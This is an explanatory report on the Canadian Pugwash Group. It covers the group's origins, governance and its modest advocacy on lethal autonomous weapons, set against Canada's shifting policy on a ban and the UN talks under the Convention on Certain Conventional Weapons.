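# The Canadian Pugwash Group and Lethal Autonomous Weapons

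## What is the Canadian Pugwash Group, and where does it come from?

The Canadian Pugwash Group (CPG) is the Canadian affiliate of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, an international movement that since 1957 has brought scientists and policy experts together to reduce the danger of war. It is a non-profit corporation with a mandate to educate people about global security. It holds conferences and roundtables and writes to ministers, mostly about nuclear weapons. More than thirty countries have national Pugwash groups, according to International Student/Young Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*, and their members take part without representing any government.

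The group still holds a policy conference most years. The Centre for International Policy Studies' *Canada and the Middle Power Challenge* (2026) lists six panels for the conference on 2 October 2026 at the University of Ottawa, on subjects from Arctic security to outer space, including one on military uses of AI. The speakers include David Angell, the associate deputy minister of foreign affairs, so senior officials still accept the group's invitations.

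Twelve directors run the group. The chair for 2025 to 2027 is Cesar Jaramillo, who used to head Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute. Peggy Mason, the vice-chair, was Canada's ambassador for disarmament from 1989 to 1995. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *Board member biographies* (2025) also list a former ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, two former staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency, a professor who teaches military officers and a retired intelligence analyst. The movement's founders were mostly physicists, but only one current director is a reactor physicist and another has a doctorate in chemistry. The rest come from diplomacy, law, the social sciences and advocacy, and none of the twelve biographies mentions AI.

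An existing member nominates each candidate for full membership, and the board elects those who have done significant professional work for the movement's goals. After consulting the board, the chair appoints associate members, who are either earlier in their careers or unable to take part regularly.

The Canadian Pugwash Group takes a position when its board endorses a text. Members also publish a good deal under their own names, and the group's website carries much of this work. The group's *Recent publications by Canadian Pugwash members* opens with a notice that members' views are not necessarily those of the organisation, so a director's newspaper article or a speaker's conference talk represents only that person's views. The international movement issues its own statements.

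### The Manifesto and the meeting

The Pugwash movement began in April 1954, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat met by chance in a BBC television studio, where both had been invited to discuss the American hydrogen bomb test. Rotblat, born in Poland, had worked on the wartime atomic bomb and left the project in 1944, once it was clear that Germany had given up its own. That December, Russell gave a radio talk on the danger of thermonuclear war to about seven million people, and scientists started writing to him. One of them, Max Born, a German physicist who had just won the Nobel Prize, suggested that a group of laureates sign a public statement.

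Russell took the idea to Albert Einstein, who told him to lead it. Russell drafted the text, and Einstein signed it a few days before he died in April 1955. Russell released it on 9 July with eleven signatories, and it became known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Its best-known line is an appeal to readers, "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest." The signatories also urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and to acknowledge publicly that "their purpose cannot be furthered by a world war", as quoted in The Catholic Register's *Anti-nuclear Pugwash movement turns 50*.

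The signatories also called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Russell had not been keen on that part. In *Taking a Stand*, Sylvia Nickerson (2013) established from Russell's correspondence that it was in the text because Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and a Communist, insisted on it.

Such a meeting took two years to arrange. The organisers wanted to hold it in India, but the Suez crisis ended that plan and left them with neither a place nor money. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist, had offered both within days of the Manifesto's release, on the condition that the scientists come to his home town of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Eaton had made a fortune in utilities and steel, lost most of it in the Depression and made another in iron ore. In January 1957 Rotblat, by then the principal organiser, advised Russell to accept the offer in a letter that McMaster University's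 *The Pugwash Conference* reproduces.

Twenty-two people met there in July 1957. McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference* lists seven Americans, three Soviets, three Japanese, two Britons, two Canadians, and one participant each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. Russell did not attend but sent a recorded statement. Eaton's summer house, Thinkers Lodge, was too small for all the guests, so some slept in railway cars and village homes. The formal sessions took place in a Masonic hall. The organisers kept reporters out, and each participant spoke only for himself, so that no one had to worry about being misquoted at home. The delegates released a joint statement at the end.

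The usual phrase "22 scientists" is slightly inaccurate, because the 22 included a Harvard lawyer, and a twenty-third man, the left-leaning physicist Eric Burhop, also took part. Rotblat and Russell agreed with Burhop to leave his name off the list of participants so that the meeting would look more politically centrist than it was. This account comes from *Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961*, a history of how the scientists and their patron fell out.

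Eaton had been hosting retreats for scholars at the house since the mid-1950s, and he saw the scientists' meeting as one more in the series. He wanted writers, philosophers and businessmen in the conversation, but Rotblat and his colleagues wanted conferences of scientists that drew on the authority of science. They had told Eaton from the start that they would control the proceedings and the publicity. Eaton's public attacks on American foreign policy then made him a liability with American foundations. In 1960 the movement's leaders in the United States published a letter reducing his role to hospitality and funding.

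Eaton deserves more credit than that, because his earlier retreats already had closed sessions, people speaking for themselves, long meals and outdoor games, much the same format that admirers later called the "Pugwash method". In a passage that Historic Nova Scotia's *Thinkers Lodge* reprints, Russell credited much of the meeting's friendliness to Eaton's tact. Rotblat chose the people and protected the meeting's independence. The Canadian group has never quite settled who founded the Conferences. One page of its website says that Eaton established them and that Rotblat was their founder.

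### The scientists who stayed out

Rotblat sent 64 invitations to the conference. Thirty people accepted and 22 attended. He later attributed many of the refusals to other engagements and some to fear of political bias, and he recalled only a small minority who thought scientists should not meddle in such matters. Rotblat was hardly a neutral witness, and Nickerson found fuller evidence in Russell's archive, in letters sent to Russell in 1955 by scientists who would not sign the Manifesto. These letters are about the Manifesto rather than the conference, but the movement later adopted the Manifesto as its charter.

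Russell argued that scientists should be involved because they had helped to create the danger and so owed the public a warning. He also thought their training in detachment would let Communist and anti-Communist scientists agree on the facts, and that their agreement would carry more weight than any politician's statement.

Some of those who declined to sign accepted the premise about detachment but drew the opposite conclusion, that scientists would lose their neutrality by signing. Lord Adrian, a British physiologist, was informally advising bodies studying the risks of bomb tests and wanted to remain "an impartial advisor". Homi Bhabha, the Indian nuclear physicist, was collecting data on the effects of the weapons and thought a public commitment would prejudice the work, though he might make a statement once it was finished.

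Other objections were about whether a declaration would be useful. Niels Bohr asked what new information it could contain when the perils were already common knowledge, and he worried that it would distract from a United Nations conference due that summer. Wolfgang Pauli doubted that physicists could agree, or that an isolated group of them had the moral force to influence governments. Some objections concerned who else would be involved. Manne Siegbahn, a Swedish physicist, wrote that the Soviet side had misused peace resolutions for propaganda. The American chemist Harold Urey did not mind Communists from Communist countries but disliked those from democracies.

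Siegbahn and Urey were responding to the politics of 1955. Adrian and Bhabha's objection is more relevant today, because it applies to any expert who both advises on a technology and campaigns about it. Russell partly accepted it. He told the geneticist Hermann Muller that a scientists' conference should not discuss how to avoid war, since scientists had no special competence in that. In his view, scientists could explain what a nuclear war would do, but they did anything further as citizens. By that standard, the Canadian group goes well beyond the role of scientists when it tells Ottawa which treaties to sign, as it regularly does.

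### A Canadian organisation

The CPG dates its earliest activity to the meeting in Nova Scotia, which two Canadians attended, the psychiatrist Brock Chisholm and J. S. Foster, but the meeting did not create the group. John Polanyi, a University of Toronto chemist who later won a Nobel Prize, was founding chairman from 1960 to 1980, according to the Canadian Pugwash Group's *About CPG*. The group worked for some thirty years before it incorporated on 12 July 1990. On 2 July 2014 it obtained a certificate of continuance under the Canada Not-for-profit Corporations Act, which moved the existing corporation under a newer statute.

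The 1995 Nobel Peace Prize went jointly to Rotblat and the international Pugwash Conferences, not to the Canadian group, for their efforts "to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics". Setsuko Thurlow, a Hiroshima survivor and member of the Canadian group, accepted the 2017 prize in Oslo on behalf of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons.

### From a conference to a letter

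The group usually produces lists of recommendations to the federal government, and the 2015 conference is the best-documented example. Canadian and American experts met in the village of Pugwash from 9 to 11 July. After a day of talks, they split into four groups, on strategic foresight, missile defence and outer space, nuclear disarmament, and conventional arms. Under the programme, each group was to propose one or two recommendations, which participants then debated in a final plenary. The conference produced thirteen recommendations. Six concerned nuclear weapons, including a call for Canada to argue inside NATO for an end to the alliance's reliance on them. One concerned lethal autonomous robots, and the rest covered subjects including armed drones, the arms trade, outer space and the war in Ukraine.

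The group's executive then endorsed the list, which went on 16 August to all party leaders, the defence and foreign ministers, the opposition critics and the members of the relevant House and Senate committees (Canadian Pugwash Group, *The Way Forward to a World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, 2015). Two years later, after a conference in Halifax, the board endorsed fourteen more recommendations and the chair signed them on its behalf (Canadian Pugwash Group, *CPG Conference, July 2017*, 2017). The first was that Canada should sign the new Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which NATO members had refused to support.

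Participants draft recommendations of this kind and the board adopts them, so they are the strongest evidence of what the group as a whole thinks. The Department of National Defence helped to pay for both conferences through a programme for outside experts, as the 2015 acknowledgements and the Canadian Pugwash Group's *Report of Proceedings* (2017) show. Both meetings still disagreed with the government on NATO's nuclear policy.

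### Borrowed eminence

The group also collects endorsements from distinguished Canadians. Canadian Leadership for Nuclear Disarmament (CLND) is a CPG project open to recipients of the Order of Canada, the country's highest civilian honour. Polanyi led it with the former senator and disarmament ambassador Douglas Roche and the peace campaigner Murray Thomson. Signatories of its appeal make a single demand, for negotiations on a verifiable treaty to eliminate nuclear weapons. The appeal had just over 500 signatures when Ceasefire.ca published *505 Order of Canada members call for treaty banning nukes*, and 1,034 when Canadian Leadership for Nuclear Disarmament published *CLND Signatories as of April 2019* (2019).

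On 20 May 2025 the project's chair, Alex Neve, wrote to Mark Carney, the new prime minister. Canadian Leadership for Nuclear Disarmament's *CLND May 20, 2025 letter to the Prime Minister* (2025) contains four requests:

- Press Russia and the United States to replace New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals, before it expired in February 2026.
- Urge Canada's nuclear-armed allies to promise never to use nuclear weapons first.
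- Move talks on banning the production of bomb material out of the Conference on Disarmament, where any member can block them, and into the UN General Assembly.
- Attend the late-2026 review conference of the prohibition treaty as an observer.

These requests are modest. In 2017 the CPG board wanted Canada to sign the prohibition treaty, but eight years later its project asked only that Canada attend as an observer. The requests are also more detailed than anything the thousand signatories had endorsed. Signing a call for a disarmament treaty does not imply a view on first use or UN procedure. Neve signed on behalf of the project's steering committee, not the CPG board.

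Jaramillo did sign for the CPG that November, when four disarmament organisations repeated the requests on first use and bomb material in a joint letter to Carney. The first request had failed by March 2026, when Canadian Leadership for Nuclear Disarmament's *Canada should lead rescue of the Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty* (2026) recorded that Moscow and Washington had let their last agreement lapse with nothing to replace it.

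### Four terms for the newer debate

The group took up autonomous weapons late in its history. A **lethal autonomous weapon** is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

The Phalanx gun on the Canadian navy's Halifax-class frigates, a last defence against missiles, is close to that line. Once a sailor switches it to automatic mode, its radar detects incoming objects, its computer identifies threats, and it fires. The definition, read literally, covers it. Yet many people who want a ban would allow the Phalanx, because it shoots at missiles rather than people, close to its own ship, with a crew ready to switch it off. They would worry a great deal about a drone that used the same process to hunt people across a city.

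**Meaningful human control** is the disputed standard for how much human judgement must remain in a decision to use force. The Phalanx gun in automatic mode meets the standard if a person only has to choose when and where it may fire and at what kind of object, but not if a person must approve each target.

**International humanitarian law** is the law of armed conflict. It requires those who fight to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. It already applies to every weapon, autonomous or not, so governments argue about whether it is enough.

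They have held much of that argument since 2014 under the **Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons** (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts certain weapons. Its members decide by consensus, which in practice lets one determined state hold up an agreement. Canadian Pugwash members know this problem well from the Conference on Disarmament, where the same rule has kept negotiations on material for nuclear bombs from starting.

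## What has the group said about autonomous weapons and other new military technologies?

The Canadian Pugwash Group has said little as a body about lethal autonomous weapons. It has published two requests to the Canadian government on the subject, one among the thirteen recommendations of 2015 and one in a paper it signed with seven other organisations in 2018. Speakers at its conferences have made fuller arguments, but they were speaking for themselves and not for the group.

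### Nothing in 2017, a ban in 2018

After the Halifax conference of July 2017, the Canadian Pugwash Group's board endorsed fourteen recommendations, none of them on autonomous weapons or AI. They cover nuclear weapons (three), UN peace operations (three), outer space (three), climate change (two), cyberspace, the Arctic and a proposed government roundtable on peace. The omission is odd because the conference's theme included existential threats to humanity, and the group had endorsed a recommendation on lethal autonomous robots only two years earlier. The list probably reflects who came to Halifax, since conference participants drafted it and nothing suggests that the board had changed its mind.

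The board did have detailed requests about space. It wanted Canada to convene the first meeting of the parties to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, hold another meeting on confidence-building measures that a UN expert group had agreed on in 2013, and write a national space policy. On cyberspace, it asked Canada only to promote international arrangements for peaceful use.

The only link to autonomous weapons is the proposed roundtable, which was to consider a submission that civil-society organisations had sent to the government's defence policy review in July 2016. The organisations issued an updated version, *Defence and Foreign Policy Priorities* (2018), in April 2018. The signatories were the Canadian Pugwash Group, the Group of 78, the Rideau Institute, Les Artistes pour la Paix, the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, PeaceQuest, Project Ploughshares and the World Federalist Movement's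 Canadian branch.

The eight organisations asked Ottawa to declare a moratorium on developing and deploying "lethal, fully-autonomous weapon systems". They also wanted Canada to use its expertise in AI, robotics and law to lead an international effort to ban these weapons. Their reason was that robots, in their view, lack the judgement and grasp of context to apply the rules of international humanitarian law that protect civilians.

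If that argument is right, existing law already forbids most uses of such weapons, and a new treaty would mainly add a clear rule that is easier to enforce. The argument would weaken if machines became good at telling soldiers from civilians, and the signatories offered no other. They also did not define "fully autonomous", so it is hard to tell how their moratorium would apply to a system like the navy's Phalanx gun. They wanted strict international rules on the use of armed drones, preferably through the United Nations, but not a ban.

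The Canadian Pugwash Group endorsed the request by signing the paper, but may not have written the request itself. A footnote credits the group with three proposals, all about nuclear weapons. The passage on autonomous weapons has no such credit and refers readers to the international campaign against killer robots. It is one paragraph in ten pages, most of which are about peacekeeping, military procurement, nuclear weapons and missile defence.

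### The case that Marijan made

On 20 October 2023 the group and the University of Ottawa's Centre for International Policy Studies held a conference on emerging technologies, with a full panel on autonomous weapons. The Centre's proceedings, *The Security Challenges of Emerging Technologies* (2023), summarise each speaker's remarks and contain no agreed recommendations.

Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares, argued that militaries were already using AI on the battlefield. Ukraine was using facial recognition to identify the dead and suspected war criminals. A Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, gathered information on military objects and relayed it to human operators. She also cited a 2021 UN report that a Turkish drone, the Kargu 2, had gone after retreating forces in Libya, which may have been the first use of an AI weapon, though nobody had confirmed this.

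Of these examples, only the Libyan case might show that autonomous weapons were already killing people. Facial recognition is not a weapon, and Marijan described the Saker Scout as leaving the decisions to people. The footnote on the Saker Scout cites a *Forbes* article whose headline describes Ukrainian drones attacking without human oversight, which does not match the summary of her talk.

She made a better point about the Kargu. Its manufacturer advertised autonomous capabilities, while Turkish officials called it semi-autonomous. Because companies gain customers by claiming autonomy and governments avoid criticism by denying it, anyone enforcing a ban would need to find out what a weapon does without trusting either.

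Marijan thought armies would stay interested in AI because it can do in 20 minutes an analysis that might take a person 100 hours. Companies were willing to test their products in active wars, and non-state armed groups could acquire drones. No one had settled who is accountable when an autonomous system hits civilians, or whether anyone could certify such a system as safe. She did not think international humanitarian law answered these questions.

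A discussion of cyber security earlier that day had included the objection that calling existing law insufficient is risky, because governments may then stop working out how it applies to new technology. The reply was that humanitarian law has few outright prohibitions and the question under it is usually whether harm was proportionate, whereas treaties that ban particular weapons are meant to protect civilians in all circumstances. Marijan wanted both regulation and prohibition. She credited the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons with helping governments understand the problem, but its consensus rule had stalled it. She also thought governments were far better at discussing military AI with allies than with adversaries.

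### Vucetic on the United States and China

Srdjan Vucetic, an international relations scholar at the University of Ottawa, explained why adversaries might not want that conversation. He saw five American advantages in military AI:

- The English language helps the country to recruit the best researchers.
- It buys almost all its weapons at home.
- It buys them on a scale that lowers the cost.
- Its industry moved first on AI platforms and can build AI tools in quantity.
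- Its forces have combat experience to use as data, and so do allies such as Ukraine and Israel.

To match these advantages, China's government picks private companies to develop AI and finances them through central funds, while in the United States industry brings proposals to the government. Vucetic expected the outcome to be decisive, because AI-powered weapons could cancel out American military superiority. He was cautious about the economics because data were scarce and he did not think a single "AI defence industry" existed to measure.

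He ended optimistically, saying that great powers can find ways to coexist and that these two need each other on climate change. His own analysis gives little support to that hope where weapons are concerned, because a government that believes the contest will be decisive has a strong reason to refuse limits, or to accept only limits that require it to give up nothing. The panel discussed one possible example, China's support for a ban on the offensive but not the defensive use of autonomous weapons. China had not explained the difference, and other countries had not pressed it to.

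### Human control of nuclear weapons

Peggy Mason, the group's vice-chair, discussed human control of weapons on the nuclear panel. In February 2023 the United States had issued a declaration on responsible military use of AI, which included a commitment to human control and involvement in every action critical to a decision on using nuclear weapons. Mason noted that the standard in American policy for other weapons is "appropriate" human judgement, which could mean none. Campaigners therefore prefer the term "meaningful human control".

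She doubted that a human presence would be enough even in the nuclear case. Drawing largely on an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, she listed ways in which it could fail:

- Systems with so much code will contain errors.
- People cannot see how an AI system reaches its conclusions.
- A system may break down in situations unlike its training.
- Operators tend to assume that the machine is right.
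- Events may move too fast for anyone to signal a wish to de-escalate.

The tendency to trust the machine is also a problem for the campaigners' standard, because an officer who approves every target the computer proposes has only nominal control.

Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, spoke after her and listed seven arms-control measures. One was guard rails on AI, cyber and other destabilising technologies. The others were about nuclear forces and the risk of surprise attack.

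### Cyber security and outer space

The cyber panel was mostly about Ukraine. Leah West, a national security lawyer, said the country had changed its laws before the Russian invasion to let the government store data in public clouds. With help from Microsoft and Amazon, it then moved civilian and military data to private servers across Europe. This worked well, but the law of war requires governments to keep civilian objects apart from military ones where they can, and Ukraine had stored the two kinds of data together. West argued that the shared servers had become military targets. She wanted legal experts to start from cases like this one, because rules written in the abstract would not work in a real war.

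Walter Dorn, a former chair of the group who teaches at the Royal Military College, proposed treating cyberspace as a global commons, like the oceans, under a new international convention. He suggested borrowing two ideas from UN peacekeeping, with impartial monitors to watch for violations and a digital buffer zone to separate the traffic of two hostile parties. He thought such a buffer could prevent incidents like one in 2019, when European internet traffic passed through China for two hours.

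West's example shows why the buffer would be hard to build. A buffer zone on land works because everyone can see where each army is. But Ukraine protected its data by spreading it across other countries' networks, so someone would first have to decide where Ukraine's cyberspace ends.

The disagreement over outer space was partly about procedure. Paul Meyer, a director of the group and a former Canadian disarmament ambassador, explained that Russia and China want a binding treaty against placing weapons in orbit, while the United States and its allies prefer voluntary confidence-building measures. A UN working group met four times in 2022 and 2023 but could not agree even on a procedural report. Diplomats were then proposing two successor groups. Meyer admitted that this was duplication but thought it might help, because each camp could discuss its preferred approach.

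Jessica West, a space security researcher at Project Ploughshares and a member of the Canadian group, said it was no longer clear whether space already contained weapons. A Chinese satellite had recently grabbed another Chinese satellite, a manoeuvre that could clear debris or disable an enemy's spacecraft. Governments call everything they do in orbit peaceful, so nobody talks openly about what is up there. West did not see how anyone could control weapons that no government admits exist, and she suggested that governments define peaceful behaviour in space more exactly. As with the Kargu, the same hardware can do both jobs, and what it is called depends on who is describing it.

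### What the last panel advised

In the closing panel on what Canada should do, Robin Collins, the group's secretary, made eight recommendations. He said Canada should develop a code of conduct for AI, possibly through a bill then before Parliament, and fund efforts to counter disinformation from authoritarian governments. He wanted it to use its 2025 G7 presidency to plan a joint response to new threats, support new UN advisory bodies on AI, and offer its expertise in verifying arms agreements. He also called for enforceable treaties on AI in general, but none of the eight recommendations mentions autonomous weapons.

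Collins had also asked a chatbot three versions of a question about a fair settlement of the war in Ukraine. Each time, in about twelve seconds, it proposed returning Crimea and the Donbas to Ukraine, with some jurisdiction for Russia. He used this to ask whether leaders would ever accept a neutral machine as arbitrator. The experiment does not show whether they would, and getting similar answers to three similar questions does not show that the settlement is fair.

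The day's topic was emerging technologies, but the other speaker, Senator Marilou McPhedran, talked about nuclear weapons, the group's oldest subject. She wanted Canada at least to observe the next meeting of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The discussion that followed was almost entirely about nuclear disarmament, and several participants agreed with her about the meeting.

The panel on autonomous weapons gave the clearest advice on the subject. It said that Canada and other middle powers should engage more strongly to break the deadlock, and that Canada needed its own political vision beyond membership in an alliance. A participant also pointed out that an instruction to support a ban had disappeared from ministers' mandate letters.

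### Later meetings

The two hosts returned to the subject at a conference on 25 October 2024, which the Centre for International Policy Studies' *Security Options for a Troubled World* (2024) summarises. Marijan was more pessimistic this time. She focused more on software that suggests targets to human commanders, which had drawn attention because of its use in Gaza. She also said that cheap drones with AI now let armies have weapons that are both precise and numerous. In 2023 she had blamed the UN deadlock partly on the consensus rule, but she now said that too many governments were comfortable letting a few disruptive ones stall progress, and that there was no political will to move the talks elsewhere.

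She also argued, as the 2018 paper had not, that machines should not make life-and-death decisions even if engineers solved every technical problem. Better technology cannot undermine this argument, but the argument will persuade only people who share its moral premise. An opponent could reply that a machine that killed fewer civilians than a frightened soldier would be the more humane choice.

Alexandra Volokhova, an AI researcher, warned that in recent studies language models had recommended escalation more often than human experts did. She did not expect governments to keep AI out of nuclear weapon systems altogether, because ordinary image-processing software may contain it. She thought specific boundaries were more achievable. She also wanted compulsory training in ethics and politics for people who study AI.

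The day before, the group had joined three other organisations in a roundtable on nuclear disarmament, which led to a report to the government, Project Ploughshares' *A Five-Point Agenda for Renewed Canadian Action on Nuclear Disarmament*. The conference proceedings include a summary of the panel on autonomous weapons.

Marijan and Meyer spoke on a panel about cyberspace and AI in October 2025, according to the Canadian Pugwash Group's *CPG-CIPS Conference* (2025). The following month, Meyer addressed the international movement's conference in Hiroshima. In *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Weapons*, Meyer (2025) began with nuclear weapons, which he called a disruptive technology in their own day. He said the science behind them is no longer new, but nothing since has matched their destructive power. Jaramillo, the chair, gave two talks there, on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and on the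 law of self-defence in the Middle East, according to the Canadian Pugwash Group's *Canadian Pugwash in Hiroshima*. In a statement after the conference, the international Pugwash Council (2025) named AI among the technologies that affect deterrence.

Members have occasionally written about AI. Douglas Roche, a past chair, published a newspaper commentary in June 2026 titled *AI widely considered the most profound shift in warfare since nuclear weapons*. The group also co-presented the October 2026 conference on middle powers, which included a panel on military AI subtitled "Can the Juggernaut be Controlled?" The Centre for International Policy Studies lists Marijan among the speakers again, along with Anna Nadibaidze, who studies the governance of military AI. By then, the international Pugwash movement had held a workshop in Rome on AI and nuclear weapons.

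### Golden Dome

In recent years, the group's attempts to change government decisions have been about missile defence. In June 2025 it issued a statement against Canadian participation in Golden Dome, President Trump's planned shield against missiles of all kinds, which would include interceptors in orbit. Jaramillo sent the statement to Prime Minister Mark Carney on 11 June, with copies to the foreign and defence ministers. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *PUGWASH and related events, October 2025 in Ottawa* (2025) reproduces the statement and the accompanying letter.

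The group's central argument is that an interceptor costs far more than the missile it has to stop, so a rival who fears that the shield might work can build more missiles, and both sides end up spending more for less security. The group added that existing American interceptors hit their targets in only about half of their highly scripted tests. Washington had put the shield's total price at $175 billion and Canada's share at $61 billion, while the US Congressional Budget Office thought the parts in space alone could cost more than $500 billion over twenty years.

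In September 2025 the group wrote to the chairs of the House of Commons defence and foreign affairs committees. Reports suggested that the government was considering dropping its long-standing restrictions on missile defence, and there had been no parliamentary debate, committee review or public consultation.

The Canadian Pugwash Group published a further statement, *Golden Dome*, on 3 March 2026. By then the figure for Canada's share had risen to about US$71 billion. The group again supported modernising NORAD, the joint Canadian-American air defence command, including defences against cruise and hypersonic missiles. It conceded that those defences could also prompt rivals to build more missiles, which is its objection to Golden Dome on a smaller scale, and proposed talks on arms restraint to address this.

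Neither the June statement nor the March one mentions AI or autonomy. This looks like a missed opportunity, because interceptors that must hit a missile within minutes of its launch would leave very little time for human judgement, and several speakers at the group's conferences had worried about that.

### How much of the advocacy concerns autonomous weapons

The main texts that the group has sent to Ottawa or issued in its own name since 2015 give a fairly clear answer.

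| Date | Text | Who backed it | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Thirteen recommendations | CPG executive | Six on nuclear weapons, one on autonomous weapons |
| 2017 | Fourteen recommendations | CPG board | Three on nuclear weapons, none on autonomous weapons |
| 2018 | Joint defence paper | CPG and seven others | A section each on nuclear weapons and missile defence, a paragraph on autonomous weapons |
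| October 2024 | Five-point agenda | CPG and three others | Nuclear disarmament |
| June 2025 | Statement and letter | CPG | Golden Dome |
| September 2025 | Letter to committee chairs | CPG | Golden Dome |
| November 2025 | Joint letter | CPG and three others | Nuclear weapons |
| March 2026 | Statement | CPG | Golden Dome |

The group has addressed autonomous weapons in one recommendation and one paragraph, both from 2018 or earlier. Since then, every text in the table has been about nuclear arms or missile defence. Members' own work has a similar focus. In autumn 2025, the Canadian Pugwash Group's home page listed 27 recent articles, talks and broadcasts by members. Judging by their titles, about a dozen dealt with nuclear matters or Golden Dome. One dealt with AI, a talk by David Harries, who chaired the group in 2017.

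The conferences are a partial exception, since they included a panel wholly or partly on military AI every year from 2023 to 2026. But the group has depended heavily on Marijan for these panels. She was on the panel every year from 2023 to 2025 and among the speakers in 2026, and her biography in the 2026 programme lists no position in the group.

The group may soon have an occasion to take a new collective position. Collins helped draft the civil-society defence paper, and according to his biography in the same programme, an update to the paper is planned for 2026.

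## Has Ottawa moved towards a ban, and did the pressure matter?

Ottawa moved towards a ban once, in December 2019, when the prime minister told his foreign minister to work for one. The government never acted on the instruction, which seems to have lapsed. In 2026 Canada promises to keep a person involved whenever its own forces use lethal force, but it has avoided committing itself to a treaty that would bind other countries. Campaigners had asked for a ban before the 2019 instruction, but there is little evidence that they influenced it, and none that the Canadian Pugwash Group did.

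### Who pressed the government

The most prominent appeal came from five AI researchers, who wrote to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau on 2 November 2017, eleven days before UN talks opened in Geneva. Ian Kerr was a law professor at the University of Ottawa, and Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Rich Sutton and Doina Precup were leading figures in machine learning. *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) asked Trudeau to make Canada the twentieth country to support a ban on weapons that remove meaningful human control from choosing targets and using lethal force, and to work with other states on a new agreement. The five reminded him that a Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, had started the process that led to the landmines treaty, and they copied the letter to the foreign and defence ministers.

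Mines Action Canada, the Canadian partner of the international campaign against landmines, said more than 200 AI researchers had signed. The University of Ottawa's page for the letter gives a figure of more than 650 signatories, probably because people kept signing. Mines Action Canada sent its programme coordinator, Erin Hunt, to the Geneva talks. When governments worried that a ban would hold back AI research in general, she could now use the letter to reply that the researchers themselves wanted one.

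Project Ploughshares did more of the detailed policy work. It told officials what a Canadian position would need, starting with a definition of human control that the Department of National Defence could accept. It could also point to industry support, since Clearpath Robotics of Waterloo, Ontario, was the first company to back a ban.

Internationally, the campaign's main organisation is Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 groups. Its steering committee had eleven members in October 2018, including Mines Action Canada and the international Pugwash Conferences, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018). The Canadian Pugwash Group was not on the committee, and there is no sign that it belongs to the coalition in its own right. However, the coalition's membership list is incomplete, so the group's absence from it is only weak evidence that it isn't a member.

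### The instruction and its disappearance

Canada first held that no new law was needed to ban weapons that made their own decisions to kill, because such weapons would already be illegal. Project Ploughshares' *Canada to support a ban on autonomous weapons* describes Canada as more an observer than a participant in the Geneva talks from 2014. The national defence policy committed the armed forces to "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force but did not define "appropriate".

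On 13 December 2019, the government released the mandate letter in which the prime minister set out the tasks of the new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne. One task was to work with other countries towards a ban on developing or using "fully autonomous weapons systems". About 30 countries supported a ban at the time, but Canada's closest allies did not. The United States and Britain stressed the benefits of such weapons, France and Germany preferred a set of principles to a treaty, and Australia objected even to the phrase "human control".

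Ten weeks later Champagne gave a speech in Montreal on his foreign-policy priorities and did not mention autonomous weapons or arms control. Project Ploughshares' *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban on autonomous weapons* (2020) allowed that he might still intend to carry out the instruction. The pandemic was also starting to disrupt the diplomatic calendar, which excuses some of the inaction in 2020. But in early 2023, Project Ploughshares' *Will Canada step up its diplomatic efforts on military AI?* concluded that Ottawa had "never implemented" the mandate and that Canadian diplomats rarely spoke in Geneva.

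By then it was unclear whether the instruction still applied to Mélanie Joly, a later foreign minister. That October, a participant at the Canadian Pugwash Group's conference said it no longer appeared in ministers' letters. Neither account identifies the first letter to omit it or gives the government's reason. Project Ploughshares suspected that Canada no longer wanted to lead on binding rules.

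Craig Martin, an international lawyer, is less critical of Canada's record since then. In *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, he describes Canada's approach in 2026 as "studied ambiguity" and calls it understandable. He credits Canadian officials with working papers on algorithmic bias and on how regulation could build on humanitarian law. But they have avoided concrete support for new binding obligations, and he also finds no meaningful domestic limits on military AI.

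In *For Canada, the march of the killer robots*, the journalist David Reevely (2026) wrote that Canada has taken a firmer line and in effect put autonomous killing machines off limits for itself. He cites the defence department's AI strategy, under which uses involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop". Martin's reading seems more accurate, because any government can rewrite a strategy and the human in the loop may add little scrutiny. Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares told Reevely that with AI support the Israeli military had gone from something like 100 targets a year to 100 a day, which is more than people can properly assess.

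### What the rolling text would prohibit

Martin wants Canada to support negotiations on the rolling text, a draft of a possible agreement. The Dutch chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW's body for autonomous weapons, introduced the text in 2024, and the group has revised it at its meetings since then. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists its five parts: a working description of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, other measures to ensure that states comply, and accountability.

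The approach gaining support among governments has two tiers. States would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with humanitarian law, and regulate the rest. This would presumably outlaw a drone that could not tell a soldier from a farmer but allow the navy's Phalanx gun, with rules about when and where a crew may switch it to automatic. Governments have not agreed which weapons belong in which tier.

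This is much less than the ban the researchers asked for in 2017, which would have covered every weapon that removes meaningful human control. The first tier covers weapons that humanitarian law arguably forbids anyway, and the second would let a government keep drones it believes are accurate enough. The standard of control is weaker too. After years of argument, most states now accept the chair's phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", under which the amount of control depends on the situation. That is close to the "appropriate human involvement" in Canada's old defence policy.

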